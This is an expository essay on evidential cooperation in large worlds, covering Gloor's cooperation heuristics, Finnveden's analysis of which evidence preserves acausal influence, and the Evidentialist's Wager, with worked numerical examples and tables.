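### From the ideal function to practical rules

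People can't calculate a Nash solution for the universe. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), Gloor describes what an ideal reasoner would do instead of guessing, but tells his readers not to attempt it. The reasoner would list the values of all cooperators and work out which projects serve each of them best in every situation. She would then choose trial weights, predict what imperfect agents would do under them, and adjust the weights until every value system gained about equally, then maximise the resulting function.

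He recommends cooperation heuristics because consulting a detailed model for every decision would take too much effort and produce too many errors. A rule that is easy to follow will miss some opportunities, especially to help people whose values are rare or complicated, but a more sensitive rule is harder to apply correctly.

The cooperators also differ in ways that could break the correlation between their decisions. Their values may be common or rare, easy or hard to benefit, and familiar or unfamiliar to others, and some would have to change their plans much more than others. Gloor gives an answer similar to Finnveden's, that the matching choice can be as abstract as using the same procedure to select a heuristic.

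Some heuristics favour convergent priorities, projects that serve several value systems but may not be the best for any of them. Four groups might cooperate on one such project while four others cooperate on another. Each group directly helps only those working on the same project, but all eight follow the same rule.

Other heuristics rely on comparative advantage, with each agent looking for a value system that she is unusually well placed to help. Gloor thinks this can produce especially large gains. An earlier draft of *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* explains that people can often coordinate on convergent priorities by ordinary means, so ECL has less to add there. But an agent who follows her comparative advantage may do something useless or harmful by her own values, and she gains only if others are equally conscientious. Gloor tentatively considers convergent priorities the safer choice,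 although this is worse for people whose values rarely coincide with anyone else's.

### Eleven steps for one altruist

Gloor offers a rough procedure to test whether people could implement ECL at all. Nora, a hypothetical lawyer, mainly wants to reduce suffering and can spend one day a week on ECL.

1. She lists only the value systems she can observe on Earth, and weights them by the number and influence of their supporters who take ECL seriously. She gives 50 per cent to reducing suffering, 45 per cent to creating happy lives and 5 per cent to preserving wild nature.
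2. She adjusts the weights for historical accidents, such as who happened to hear about ECL first. Surveys suggest that many more people care about nature than her list implies, so she changes the weights to 45, 40 and 15 per cent.
3. She asks supporters of each value system which projects they favour, and checks their reasoning where she can.
4. She decides at random whether to study values she knows little about. She gives nature a one-in-six chance, rolls a six and spends a month learning about conservation.
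5. She changes projects that would set groups against each other. For example, she drops an essay attacking people who want to create happy lives.
6. She looks for projects that would benefit nearly everyone but are at the top of nobody's list, and finds one on mediation between states.
7. She notes whose values lost most from the changes in step 5 and gives them extra weight. She also gives extra weight to projects that help many groups.
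8. She compares herself with other people interested in ECL. None of them knows both law and conservation, so she concentrates on drafting legal protection for a wetland. If several projects had suited her equally well, she would have chosen among them by a weighted lottery.
9. She spends an hour each month looking for an easy way to help a value system picked at random.
10. She meets other supporters of ECL so that they can divide the work according to their abilities.
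11. She checks her plan against Oesterheld's list of heuristics, in case the procedure has led her to something crazy.

Nora now works mainly for a cause that had 5 per cent of the weight when she started. If she thinks wild animals suffer a great deal, her project may even be bad by her own values. She has a reason to continue only if distant agents who follow the same procedure do enough for her values.

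The conservationists she helps may not be correlated with her. Helping them serves values that correlated agents elsewhere may also hold, so she doesn't need to check whether the conservationists return the favour. Gloor recognises that this gives sceptics a reason to fake an interest in ECL to attract help, though he thinks faking it would be a terrible idea.

He admits that many steps depend on intuition, and that the procedure might produce no gains once one allows for all the ways it could go wrong. He hopes that if people sincerely look for the rule that is best for everyone, their mistakes will favour each value system about as often as they harm it. However, people's own values may influence which mistakes they make.

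### Following a different rule from the one you think you follow

Gloor uses "superrationalizing" to describe a failure in which someone acts on a different rule from the one she thinks she is following. His invented example contrasts Straightforwardists, who favour projects that most other cooperators also like, with Complicatedists, who get little or nothing from those projects.

The Straightforwardists might decide that they needn't think hard about the compromise and can support whatever benefits many value systems, including their own. They expect others to reason just as crudely. But they accept crude reasoning only because they gain when everyone uses it. The Complicatedists don't have that reason, so the Straightforwardists' choice is poor evidence of what the Complicatedists will do.

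An example with invented numbers shows why the Complicatedists would object. Ten agents each have different values, and a popular project benefits all of these values except Complicatedism. Each agent can produce 1 for her own values, or work on the popular project and produce 0.5 for each of the nine values it benefits. One of the ten could also produce 4 for Complicatedism.

| What the ten agents do | Each of the nine gets | Complicatedism gets |
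|---|---|---|
| Everyone serves her own values | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone works on the popular project | 5 | 0 |
| Nine work on it, and the well-placed agent helps Complicatedism | 4.5 | 4 |

Under the rule "help what most values like", the Complicatedists do worse than they would without any cooperation. They should therefore stay out and serve themselves, which leaves the nine with 4.5 each. The nine get the same amount if the well-placed agent helps Complicatedism, so including it leaves them no worse off than losing its supporter would. But agents who compared simple totals would miss this opportunity, because the popular project produces 4.5 per agent and the special one only 4. The compromise therefore has to give extra weight to values that are hard to benefit. Gloor makes the same point about calling a project good from the perspective of ECL. If people choose any project that the compromise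 counts as positive, without looking for the best one, some groups can still predictably lose.

Complicatedists can deceive themselves too. Afraid that others will overlook them, they might devote themselves to an even more obscure view, Supercomplicatedism, and expect others to take equal care of minorities. But their care comes from their own exposed position, which most other cooperators don't share.

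They might also make the opposite mistake and work on the popular project for the common good, trusting that somebody well placed will help them in return. Gloor thinks this could be sound in theory, but it depends on how carefully they made their decision. If they chose the popular project because it was easy and respectable, and never checked whether they were well placed to help some neglected group, they have no reason to expect that the people who benefit from the project will look for neglected groups to help either.

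Lotteries such as Nora's carry a similar risk. Someone might promise to study an obscure value system if she rolls five sixes in a row, which happens about once in 7,800 attempts. She will probably never find out whether she would keep the promise, but if she wouldn't, she can't count on distant agents to keep theirs.

### Whether to include only familiar values

Nora's first step leaves out every value system she can't observe on Earth. Gloor supports this restriction because people are best placed to help values they understand. If agents everywhere follow the same rule, each civilisation helps the values it knows, and nobody has to speculate about aliens.

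One objection to a narrow list of value systems is that it excludes most of the agents in the universe. If including more value systems gives more agents a reason to join the compromise, a narrow list should produce less help in return.

Gloor replies that every additional participant is also owed a share of everyone's effort. Suppose a compromise covers three equally common value systems, and each gets a third of every cooperator's effort. A compromise that covers 300 has a hundred times as many cooperators, but each value system gets only a three-hundredth of each cooperator's effort. Each value system therefore receives the same total effort as before, and everyone has to spend more time learning about unfamiliar priorities. The benefit of adding a participant depends on whether it brings better opportunities for trade. For the same reason, Gloor denies that the wider reach of decisions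 under ECL creates a strong wager in its favour.

This reply works best when many civilisations contain a similar mix of values. It is less convincing for someone whose values are almost unknown outside her own civilisation, because few distant agents would have them on their lists. She would gain more from a rule that occasionally included unfamiliar values, but her wish for such a rule may be another case of superrationalizing. Gloor would make an exception for any value system from which he expected large gains. To apply this exception to aliens, however, one would need the knowledge that the restriction was meant to make unnecessary.

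### Choosing as if one didn't know one's position

In the compromises discussed so far, each cooperator expects to gain, given what she knows now. Under an updateless compromise, she would instead follow the deal she would have accepted before learning whether her values were easy or hard to promote.

Gloor compares this with sharing a pizza with his brother. They would normally take half each, but one of them might be much hungrier and like pizza more. If they had agreed on a rule long before, when neither knew who would be hungrier, both could have expected to do better by giving the hungrier brother a larger share. An updateless agent keeps to that rule even when he gets the smaller share.

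The same reasoning could justify the outcome that Treutlein rejected, in which one player loses 1 and the other gains 3. If both had thought they were equally likely to end up in either position, each would have expected to gain 1 on average. Treutlein replies that even updateless players start with some beliefs about their prospects, and the deal has to look good given those beliefs.

An updateless compromise could therefore favour values that are easy to benefit. The earlier draft of *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests that supporters of such a compromise might not need the final adjustment that makes everyone's gains roughly equal. Straightforwardists would benefit, while Complicatedists would have to accept losses because they might have been Straightforwardists.

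Gloor doubts that people could keep such a commitment after discovering that they would lose by it. Like Carlsmith, he also sees no obvious point of ignorance from which to make it. Even someone who has barely thought about ECL probably has a rough idea of whether her values would benefit. If she commits because she expects to benefit, her decision tells her little about people who expect to lose, and they may not commit at all. Gloor thinks ECL is already hard enough without this further speculation.

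He does allow a more modest commitment. A person could resolve now to act as if she had made an earlier promise, if careful thought later convinces her that making it would have been rational at the time.

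## Whether learning more helps or destroys the cooperation

Under EDT, an agent can lose a great deal by knowing more, contrary to what the case for settling the questions first assumes. Her choice is evidence about another agent's choice only while she is unsure what that agent does. Once she finds out, she loses her influence and, with it, her reason to cooperate.

Suppose each player in the game between near copies finds a sealed envelope in her room containing an accurate forecast of what the other player will do. If she opens it and reads that her copy will give, she gets 11 by taking and 10 by giving. If she reads that her copy will take, she gets 1 by taking and nothing by giving. So she takes in either case. Her copy reasons as she does and probably opens the other envelope, so they end up with 1 each. If both leave the envelopes sealed, both give and get 10 each. Under EDT, she should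 therefore not look, even though looking does not itself reduce her payoff.

*Implications of ECL* describes this as a loss of power, since people who follow EDT can influence only what they haven't yet learned about. Switching to another decision theory wouldn't easily solve the problem, because information can harm followers of every decision theory formalised so far.

But the envelope shows what the other player does. Learning what she wants or how she reasons might be harmless. A comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* suggests that learning a lot about a partner helps in acausal trade, where each side predicts the other, but harms ECL. The commenter suspects that the difference comes from the kinds of things one might learn. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023), tries to work out which kinds an agent should look for.

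He leaves out cases like the envelope by making what he calls the "no prediction" assumption. Alice can affect Bob's beliefs about her only through her acausal influence on a single choice of his. Let $O$ be anything Bob might observe, apart from his own choice and its effects, and let $X$ and $Y$ be any two acts open to Alice. Then

$$p_A(O \mid X) = p_A(O \mid Y),$$

where $p_A$ stands for Alice's prior probabilities. In other words, she doesn't think that her act makes any such observation more or less likely. Finnveden also assumes that decisions correlate only because the agents think they may be following similar algorithms.

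### Leaving the decision to someone who knows more

An agent who puts off a decision until she has done more research leaves it to a better-informed successor, who may be her later self. Finnveden asks what an agent who follows EDT would want that successor to do.

In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay \$1 to send the other \$10. Each successor can be either a machine that never pays or an updateless agent that does whatever looks best by its chooser's original probabilities. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either, and she is almost certain that two updateless agents would act alike. But she believes her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what any successor will do.

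If Alice chooses the updateless agent, it will pay. Paying costs \$1 and gives a one-in-two chance of \$10, so the expected gain is \$4, compared with about nothing for not paying. But if Alice expects Bob's updateless agent to pay, Bob's side is worth \$5 to her whichever successor she chooses. She then expects \$4 if her own successor pays and \$5 if it doesn't, so she chooses the machine.

The updateless agent is correlated with its counterpart, but Alice isn't correlated with anyone when she makes her choice, so the updateless agent's cooperation would only lose her a dollar. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an agent who follows EDT wants its successor to benefit the agents with whom it was correlated when it chose the successor, and to ignore any correlations the successor acquires later. The example relies on the no-prediction assumption. If Alice and Bob could see each other's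 successors, Alice would do much better with the updateless agent.

This is awkward for someone who plans to research first and cooperate later. Suppose Alice's decisions correlate today with those of a distant agent, but years of study change her thinking so much that they correlate with a stranger's instead. Her later self then has a reason to help the stranger, from whom Alice today expects nothing, and no reason to help her original partner. If that partner has also decided to study first, his later self will have no reason to help her either.

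One response is to commit early. Chi and Aldred mention that an agent might need to do this to get the full benefit of ECL, because her acausal influence might decrease over time. The commitment needn't specify who will benefit. On Finnveden's analysis, Alice would want her successor to keep gathering evidence about who her partners were when she committed, and to change whom it helps accordingly. He isn't sure exactly what procedure the successor should follow.

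### Help for those who can influence you

It might seem obvious that Alice should find out whom she can influence. Finnveden argues that she should find out who can influence *her*.

This matters only when influence is lopsided, which can happen without anybody making a mistake. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, and each can pay \$1 to send \$10 to the person on her right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person has paid. (Somebody has to go first, so a randomly chosen player gets a random report.) Each player then has little influence over the person on her right, whose choice she probably already knows, but may have a lot over the person on her left. She should still pay, because only the person on her left can send her money, and her paying is evidence that this person pays too.

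Finnveden's main example has no reports and takes the influences as given. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay \$1 to send \$3 to either of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has 0.5 over Carol, and Carol has 0.5 over Alice. Nobody has any influence in the opposite direction.

If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If she sends money to Carol instead, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, and she can expect to gain \$0.50 (0.5 × \$3 − \$1). So each player should help the one who can influence her, as Chi and Aldred also concluded about a circle of this kind. Finnveden uses Carlsmith's explanation that one should act as one wants the people one can influence to act. This works only if the chain of influence eventually leads back to Alice, or perhaps if it never ends.

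Now suppose that the 0.5 reflects uncertainty about three independent facts, each as likely to be true as false. Alice has complete influence over Bob if fact *a* is true and none if it is false. Fact *b* determines Bob's influence over Carol in the same way, and fact *c* determines Carol's influence over Alice. Each player can look up any of these facts for \$0.10, and each chooses a complete policy in advance. The table shows what Alice can expect from three policies.

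| Alice's policy | Evidence | Paid to send to Carol | Received from Bob | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send without looking anything up | \$0 | \$1.00 | \$1.50 | **\$0.50** |
| Send only if she can influence Bob (*a*) | \$0.10 | \$0.50 | \$0.75 | **\$0.15** |
| Send only if Carol can influence her (*c*) | \$0.10 | \$0.50 | \$1.50 | **\$0.90** |

Looking up either fact halves Alice's payments, because half the time she learns that the condition doesn't hold. The policies differ in what Bob does when he follows the matching policy.

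If Alice sends only when she can influence Bob, he sends only when he can influence Carol. Alice then benefits from her influence only if *a* and *b* are both true, which happens a quarter of the time. She doesn't care whether Bob can influence Carol, but her policy is evidence that he will make his help depend on it.

If Alice instead sends only when Carol can influence her, Bob sends only when Alice can influence him, which is again fact *a*. Whenever Alice's choice affects Bob's policy, *a* is true, so he finds that his condition holds and sends the money. Alice therefore receives no less money.

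Alice should therefore pay up to \$0.50 to learn *c*. Acting on *a* would leave her worse off even if looking it up were free, since she would net \$0.25 instead of \$0.50. Checking both facts and sending only if both are true would bring her \$0.30.

Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild". It seems to imply that Alice should go with her first instinct about whom she can influence, use it to decide how interested she is in cooperating, and never think about the question again. He doesn't believe this is quite right, but says it is closer to the truth than he expected and remains puzzled by it.

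### Which evidence to buy and which to leave alone

The puzzle mostly disappears when influence is mutual. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay \$1 to send the other \$3, and can both look up the same fact. If the fact is true, each has an influence of 0.5 over the other, and paying gains \$0.50 on average. If it is false, the influence is only 0.1, and paying loses \$0.70 on average. If the two cases are equally likely, a player who always pays loses \$0.10 on average, while one who looks first and pays only if the fact is true gains \$0.25 minus the price of looking. So both should look if looking costs less than \$0.25, as common sense would suggest.

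Alice and Bob should also look at the evidence first if they start with different opinions. If Alice thinks the fact has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, looking first is still worth \$0.05 to her, before subtracting the cost of the evidence. She might do even better by betting against Bob, who could send her money if the fact turns out false, which she thinks much more likely, while she sends him money if it turns out true. Finnveden finds this odd but not alarming, since people with mistaken beliefs can lose by betting on anything.

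Evidence of this sort is safe because it doesn't reduce anyone's influence on average. Let $d$ be Carol's influence over Alice by Carol's own probabilities, and suppose Alice is about to learn whether some fact $e$ is true. If it is true, Carol's influence becomes $d_T$, and if it is false, $d_F$. Under the no-prediction assumption, Carol's act doesn't make $e$ more or less likely, so

$$p(e)\,d_T + p(\text{not } e)\,d_F = d.$$

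An influence of 0.5 might turn out to be 1 or 0, but the average is still 0.5. Alice will care more about Carol in some cases and less in others, without predictably neglecting her.

This fails if Alice takes her own decision into account when she estimates Carol's influence. Given that decision, the probability that Alice sends the money is either 1 or 0 whatever Carol does, so she estimates Carol's influence as zero. Finnveden guesses that, under the no-prediction assumption, Alice can safely use any information except her own choice and its effects.

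That covers evidence about who had influence over Alice when she chose. An agent who follows ordinary EDT and keeps deciding afresh must also worry that her correlations might change as she learns, as in the successor example, and that she might learn too much about her bargaining position.

Suppose that either Alice or Bob will gain power, with equal probability. Whoever gains it can produce either 10 units of what they value themselves, or 7 units of what each of them values. If both commit to sharing, each expects 7 instead of 5. But if Alice learns that she has the power before she has committed, she has no reason to share, because she would give up 3 and get nothing in return. Learning this too early destroys a deal that was good for both, and avoiding that loss is also the motive for an updateless compromise.

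Finnveden compares the problem to a market whose traders don't know how useful the goods are. If they investigate, each good can go to whoever has most use for it. But their findings also change the prices of the goods each trader brought. These price changes only move wealth between traders, and traders who dislike risk would prefer to avoid them. It might be best for everyone to fix their bargaining power according to present beliefs and only then investigate, though he says he has by no means shown this.

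Another obstacle is that real people can't reliably bind their later selves. Suppose Alice could get evidence today about whether Carol can influence her decisions. If the evidence is only about today's decision, tomorrow's Alice won't act on it. If it is only about tomorrow's decision, today's Alice has no reason to want it. The evidence is worth having if it is about both decisions. It may also be worth having if today's Alice and tomorrow's Alice have different partners, as long as those partners have the same values.

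### Predictions that nobody can check

Finnveden gives two examples of what a fact like *a* might be. In the first, Alice doesn't know which algorithm Bob follows, and *a* is the fact that it resembles her own. In the second, she already knows everything she ever will about both algorithms, but not how to get from that knowledge to a probability that Bob acts as she does. Here *a* is true if careful reflection would lead her to conclude that the correlation is strong. He expects strange difficulties in the second case, because Alice isn't missing any information about the world.

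Different agents might reach different answers on reflection, with nothing to show which is right. An estimate of Alice's influence combines a prediction of what Bob does if she gives with a prediction of what he does if she takes. She will either give or take, so even if she later found out what Bob did, she could check only the prediction for the act she chose.

Alice can't fix this by imagining the other case more carefully. If she and Bob each follow a fixed algorithm, mathematics determines what Alice's algorithm produces in a given situation. Any other output is as impossible as a different tenth digit of pi. Alice can consider it only because she hasn't finished the calculation, and nobody can work out what Bob would do if mathematics were different.

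Agents instead use rules of thumb, which they have learned from mathematical questions with checkable answers. Any two capable agents will come to agree about most of those questions, but they may do so using different rules of thumb, which can give different answers in cases that nobody ever checks. So two agents could agree on every verifiable fact about both their algorithms and still disagree about how strongly they correlate.

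Suppose Alice is considering a commitment to cooperate with Bob. She predicts from her rules of thumb that he would respond badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob would have followed his own rules of thumb and cooperated in return. Both miss out, and neither discovers a mistake, because the predictions were about a commitment that Alice never made. This could happen repeatedly. Agents who meet can occasionally try an unexpected act and see what happens, at the risk of upsetting cooperation that was already working. Agents who never observe each other can't learn even this way.

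People on the same side of a trade can try to resolve their disagreements. Suppose two researchers want to know whether spending a little on a distant AI's values is evidence that the AI will spend a little on theirs. One thinks the AI will do so with probability 0.9 if they help it and 0.3 if they don't. The other thinks the probability is almost the same either way. They can't test either view on the AI, but they can test the methods behind their estimates on many other questions about algorithms whose answers they can look up, then trust the method that predicts better. It would be more thorough to pool all their rules of thumb from the start and compare how well each predicts everything that either researcher has observed, though this would take far more computation.

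Both procedures assume that a method that does well on checkable questions also does well on the rest. People often make such assumptions, but here they would never find out if they were wrong. Too much practice is also a risk, because a method that has learned from enough closely related mathematics might reveal what the distant AI actually does, and then the researchers' decision would no longer be evidence about it.

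Agreement between two researchers also doesn't show that the AI would agree with them. Some beliefs about correlation, such as the belief that near copies act alike, are so useful that any successful agent would probably acquire them. Very capable agents might also converge on a common core of efficient methods. But ECL depends on correlations between agents with different values and histories, and it is much less clear that a common core would settle what agents believe about those correlations.

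Buhler starts from the opposite assumption, that whether two agents' decisions correlate is an objective fact. He acknowledges that this is controversial, but thinks his conclusions would be the same without it. They mostly would, because even if correlation is only a matter of Alice's probabilities, the fragility of human reasoning is still a reason for her to keep those probabilities low.

The assumption matters more for his warning that Alice may turn out to be a "sucker", who helps others and gets nothing back. If correlation is objective, she is a sucker whenever it is absent, however sensible her beliefs were. If it isn't objective, there may be no fact about correlation for her to have missed beyond the ordinary facts behind her estimate. She can still be wrong about those. For example, if the other player is a machine that gives no matter what, her giving doesn't make its giving more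 likely, and a rule of thumb that implies otherwise is mistaken.

Finnveden points out that if there are only agents and their probabilities, it isn't clear why influence should usually be mutual, since agents may rely on different intuitions. Lopsided cases like the circle could then be common. To follow his advice for such cases, Alice has to find out whether Carol believes she can influence Alice, or would believe it if Carol knew more. There is a fact about what Carol believes whether or not correlation itself is objective, so Alice doesn't need to discover a true correlation.

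### What an agent can safely study

For someone who takes ECL seriously, research into what other agents want, and what would help them, is useful. It is also fairly safe, because she can learn, for example, that evolved creatures tend to care about their relatives without learning whether any of them cooperate with distant strangers. But she may learn how rare her own values are, or how easy they are to promote, and then want a different compromise. She can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how far such findings may change the share she gives to others.

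Theoretical work on why decisions correlate, such as DiGiovanni's model tying correlation to shared values, is also worth doing. If the model is right, she can drop many cooperative plans, and otherwise she has more reason to pursue them. Potential partners with other values need to know whether it is right for the same purpose, as in Finnveden's mutual case. She also wouldn't learn what any particular distant agent has decided from a general argument about how agents make decisions.

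Surveying how people respond to the argument for ECL is riskier, though it seems the obvious way to estimate how similarly people with different values decide. With each response she sees, her own decision adds less evidence about what others do, which reduces her influence. If she surveys mainly people with other values, her influence over them may fall further than her influence over people who share hers, which would worsen the ratio that matters for cooperation. Finnveden's proof that evidence preserves average influence doesn't cover such surveys. Its no-prediction assumption excludes evidence about what distant agents do, and the responses are such evidence if distant agents' choices correlate with those of people on Earth.

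Detailed simulation of distant agents is the kind of research most dangerous to cooperation. Simulations accurate enough to meet Buhler's standard would probably show Alice those agents' decisions as well as their values, which would amount to opening the envelope. Nobody can run such simulations today, but a later civilisation with much more computing power might. People who leave ECL to their successors therefore have a reason to want them to settle on a policy of cooperation, or at least on what they should avoid learning, before they run any.

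## Whether large stakes settle the matter despite low confidence

An agent may never learn whether EDT or CDT is right, and some of the research that could help her find out would also weaken her reasons to cooperate. But she might be able to choose without knowing, if wrongly following one theory would be much worse than wrongly following the other. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure between the two theories should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. Two of the co-authors, Oesterheld and Treutlein, had each reached the argument independently.

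### One dose or ten

An altruist has two boxes in front of her. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or none. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already guessed what she will do, and put ten doses in box B if the guess was that she would take only that box. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty.

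Under CDT, she should take both boxes, because her choice can't change what is in box B, and box A saves one more life. Under EDT, she should take only box B, because she can then expect 9.9 doses, compared with 1.1 if she takes both. So choosing correctly gains 1 dose under CDT and 8.8 under EDT.

Suppose she gives CDT a 99 per cent chance of being right and EDT 1 per cent. If she weights the stakes by these probabilities, they come to 0.99 doses under CDT and 0.088 under EDT, so she should take both boxes.

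The result changes in a large world, where many other agents presumably face similar choices and reason somewhat as she does. Suppose each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to take only box B if she does. Each then adds 0.088 doses to the stakes under EDT, because an altruist cares about lives saved elsewhere as much as lives saved here. They add nothing under CDT, because she doesn't cause their choices.

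| Correlated agents | Doses at stake under EDT | EDT stakes weighted by 1% | CDT stakes weighted by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.088 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 96.8 | 0.968 | 0.99 |
| 1,025 | 99.0 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 888.8 | 8.888 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 correlated agents, she should still take both boxes, but the two choices tie at 1,025, and above that she should take only box B. MacAskill and colleagues consider these figures conservative. They cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Even if she gave EDT a one-in-a-million chance, about 11.4 million correlated agents would be enough to favor taking only box B. MacAskill and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about how many such agents there are and how strongly they correlate.

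The argument also applies to someone who is undecided between CDT and a non-causal theory other than EDT, such as FDT. But it doesn't help her choose among non-causal theories. For example, EDT and updateless theories disagree about the termite letters, but correlated agents can raise the stakes under both.

### Hedging between theories

The calculation assumes that she should hedge, which means giving weight to a theory she thinks is probably wrong if enough is at stake under it. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In the first, box A contains a stick of gum and box B may contain a million doses of the cure. Most people would feel she should take only box B, since taking both risks a million lives for some gum. In the second, box A contains a million doses, and box B may contain another million and a stick of gum. Taking both seems right here, because a million lives are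 at stake under CDT and only the gum under EDT. Someone who hedges can reach both of these conclusions, though neither theory supports both on its own.

They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct and costs \$5 to read. Neither theory recommends buying it, because whichever one is right, she would do better to follow it straight away and keep the \$5. Yet refusing to spend \$5 seems reckless when lives depend on the choice, which suggests that what she should do depends partly on her uncertainty.

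Hedging leads to a regress. Someone who is unsure about decision theory should also be unsure how to deal with that uncertainty. To decide between hedging and, for example, simply following the theory she finds most likely, she needs a further theory, about which she may also be unsure, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues don't solve this problem. They leave open whether people should hedge, and argue only that if people should hedge, they should generally do what EDT recommends.

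She must also be able to compare the stakes under the two theories. People who are unsure between moral theories have no agreed way to do this, but the authors think it is easier here. EDT and CDT use different probabilities, but neither determines how valuable an outcome is, so an altruist can give a life saved the same value under both.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" responds to the concern that this common scale unfairly favours EDT with a case in which it favours CDT. An altruist can take \$10,000 for a charity and perhaps \$20,000 more, in boxes like those in the cure example. Her evil twin always makes the same choice with sums half as large, and gives the money to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Without the twin, \$9,600 would be at stake under EDT. The twin halves this to \$4,800, while the stakes under CDT remain \$10,000. The common scale therefore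 doesn't ensure that EDT has more at stake, because the stakes under EDT also depend on who is correlated with her.

### An infinite universe

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many copies of her who face the same choice. The total number of doses is then infinite whatever she does. Ten doses for each copy add up to no more than one dose for each, so EDT seems to give her no reason to prefer either option.

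One solution is to compare larger and larger regions centred on her, an approach MacAskill and colleagues take from work by Peter Vallentyne, Shelly Kagan and Frank Arntzenius. An act is better than another if every region beyond some size has a higher expected value under that act. Larger regions include more correlated agents, so the stakes under EDT increase without limit, while the stakes under CDT stay at one dose. For any credence in EDT above zero, taking only box B is therefore better once the region is large enough. The exchange rate between the two theories doesn't matter either, as long as it is finite.

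This method can give different verdicts on worlds that contain the same people at the same levels of welfare. Suppose some agents tend to do the opposite of what she does. If the people they save were all moved closer to her than the people saved by agents who act as she does, the method would favour taking both boxes, although nobody's welfare would have changed. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, on which one world is at least as good as another if it contains the same people and each is at least as well off. Amanda Askell has shown that this principle and some other plausible assumptions together imply that many infinite worlds can't be ranked against one another.

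So "The Evidentialist's Wager" reaches a more limited conclusion for infinite worlds. Someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view on which the wager works, but she might still distrust an argument that works for any credence above zero. The paper introduces hedging for theories whose credences aren't very different, and a theory with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right is a much harder case.

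### Betting on size and correlation

Besides a non-causal decision theory, ECL requires a large universe and correlations with agents who aren't exact copies, and an agent can bet on these too. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) outlines three wagers for the view that ECL has practical implications.

An example with invented numbers shows how a bet on the size of the universe could work. Suppose an agent who follows EDT gives a 1 per cent chance to a universe with a million agents, each of whom is 1 percentage point more likely to take an action if she takes it. In that universe, her choice is evidence that about 10,000 more agents will do the same. Multiplied by the 1 per cent chance, this is 100 acts, compared with about one, her own, if she is alone. She should therefore choose mainly on the assumption that the universe is large.

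A similar example illustrates Treutlein's wager on higher correlations. Suppose an agent has a thousand exact copies, and a billion other agents resemble her. If she correlates only with her copies, her choice is evidence about a thousand acts. If she also has 1 percentage point of influence over each of the others, her choice is evidence about ten million more. She should plan mainly for the second possibility, even if she gives it only a 1 per cent chance.

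But she could accept this wager and still ignore other values completely, as the reader who commented on Finnveden's essay objected. If all billion of them share her values, the wager gives her a reason to serve those values, which she would have done anyway.

### From following EDT to helping other values

In the cure example, the correlated agents have nothing to trade, because she values every life they save and wants all of them to take only box B. ECL, by contrast, asks her to give up something she values for the sake of something others value, so the large stakes can count against her as well as for her.

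Suppose a million agents share her values and another million have different ones. Each can produce 1 unit of value by its own group's values or 10 by the other group's. If she helps the other group, each agent who shares her values is 2 percentage points more likely to do the same. She doesn't know whether her influence is broad and extends equally to the other group, or narrow and limited to her own. The table shows how much her values gain or lose if she helps. The EDT figures leave out her own act because its effect is negligible.

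| Her influence | Under EDT | Under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | +180,000 | −1 |
| Narrow | −20,000 | −1 |

If her influence is narrow, 20,000 more agents who share her values each give up 1, and her values gain nothing in return. If it is broad, her values still lose 20,000, but they gain 200,000 because 20,000 agents in the other group each provide 10.

Both figures are so large that the 1 she loses under CDT hardly matters, even if she gives EDT only a 1 per cent chance of being right. But whether she should help still depends on which row she is in. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her influence is broad, helping loses 18,000 on average under EDT, and she breaks even at 10 per cent.

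A small chance that CDT is wrong was enough in the cure example because the loss if CDT is right stays at one dose, however large the universe is. Here, both the loss if her influence is narrow and the gain if it is broad grow with the universe, so a larger universe can't make up for low confidence that her influence reaches people with other values. She has to estimate that reach, and the case for keeping her plans unchanged depends on it being small.

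### More partners, less attention from each

In his CLR post on cooperation heuristics, Gloor objected to a wager from scope because every additional value system also takes a share of everyone's attention. This answers the argument for cooperating because there are so many potential partners, but not MacAskill and colleagues' argument, which compares EDT with CDT.

Suppose each value system has a million perfectly correlated supporters, and cooperation doubles what each system gets from 1 million units to 2 million. In a universe ten times as large, with ten times as many supporters of every value system, each system would gain 10 million units from cooperation instead of 1 million. The stakes under CDT would stay the same. But if studying unfamiliar values took so much effort that cooperation achieved 10 per cent less than working separately, that loss would also be ten times as large.

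### Agents who could cancel the stakes

Some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what she does. Others may make the same choice but want the opposite outcome, like the evil twin. In either case, her taking only box B is evidence of something she considers bad. If these opponents exactly balanced her allies, EDT would favor neither option, and her decision would depend on CDT alone.

MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. They add that if the opponents were a large majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT.

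This reply depends on how many allies and opponents actually exist, but the agent has to choose according to what she believes. Suppose she is sure that one side outnumbers the other by a million but thinks each side is equally likely to be the larger one. The two possibilities cancel, so under EDT only the 8.8 doses from her own boxes are at stake. If she gives EDT a 1 per cent chance, she should take both boxes.

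She could investigate which side is larger, but this would change whose choices are correlated with hers. In a simple example, she has 60 allies for every 40 opponents, and the opponents are copies of her with reversed values. Her allies find evidence that most agents who reason like them share their values. The opponents do the same research and find that most such agents do not share theirs. The two groups now have different evidence, so their reasoning no longer matches, and each agent's choice is evidence only about its own side. Agents in both groups then get more for their own ends by taking only box B. Real agents are less alike than this, and some members of the minority would mistake themselves for the majority through bad luck.

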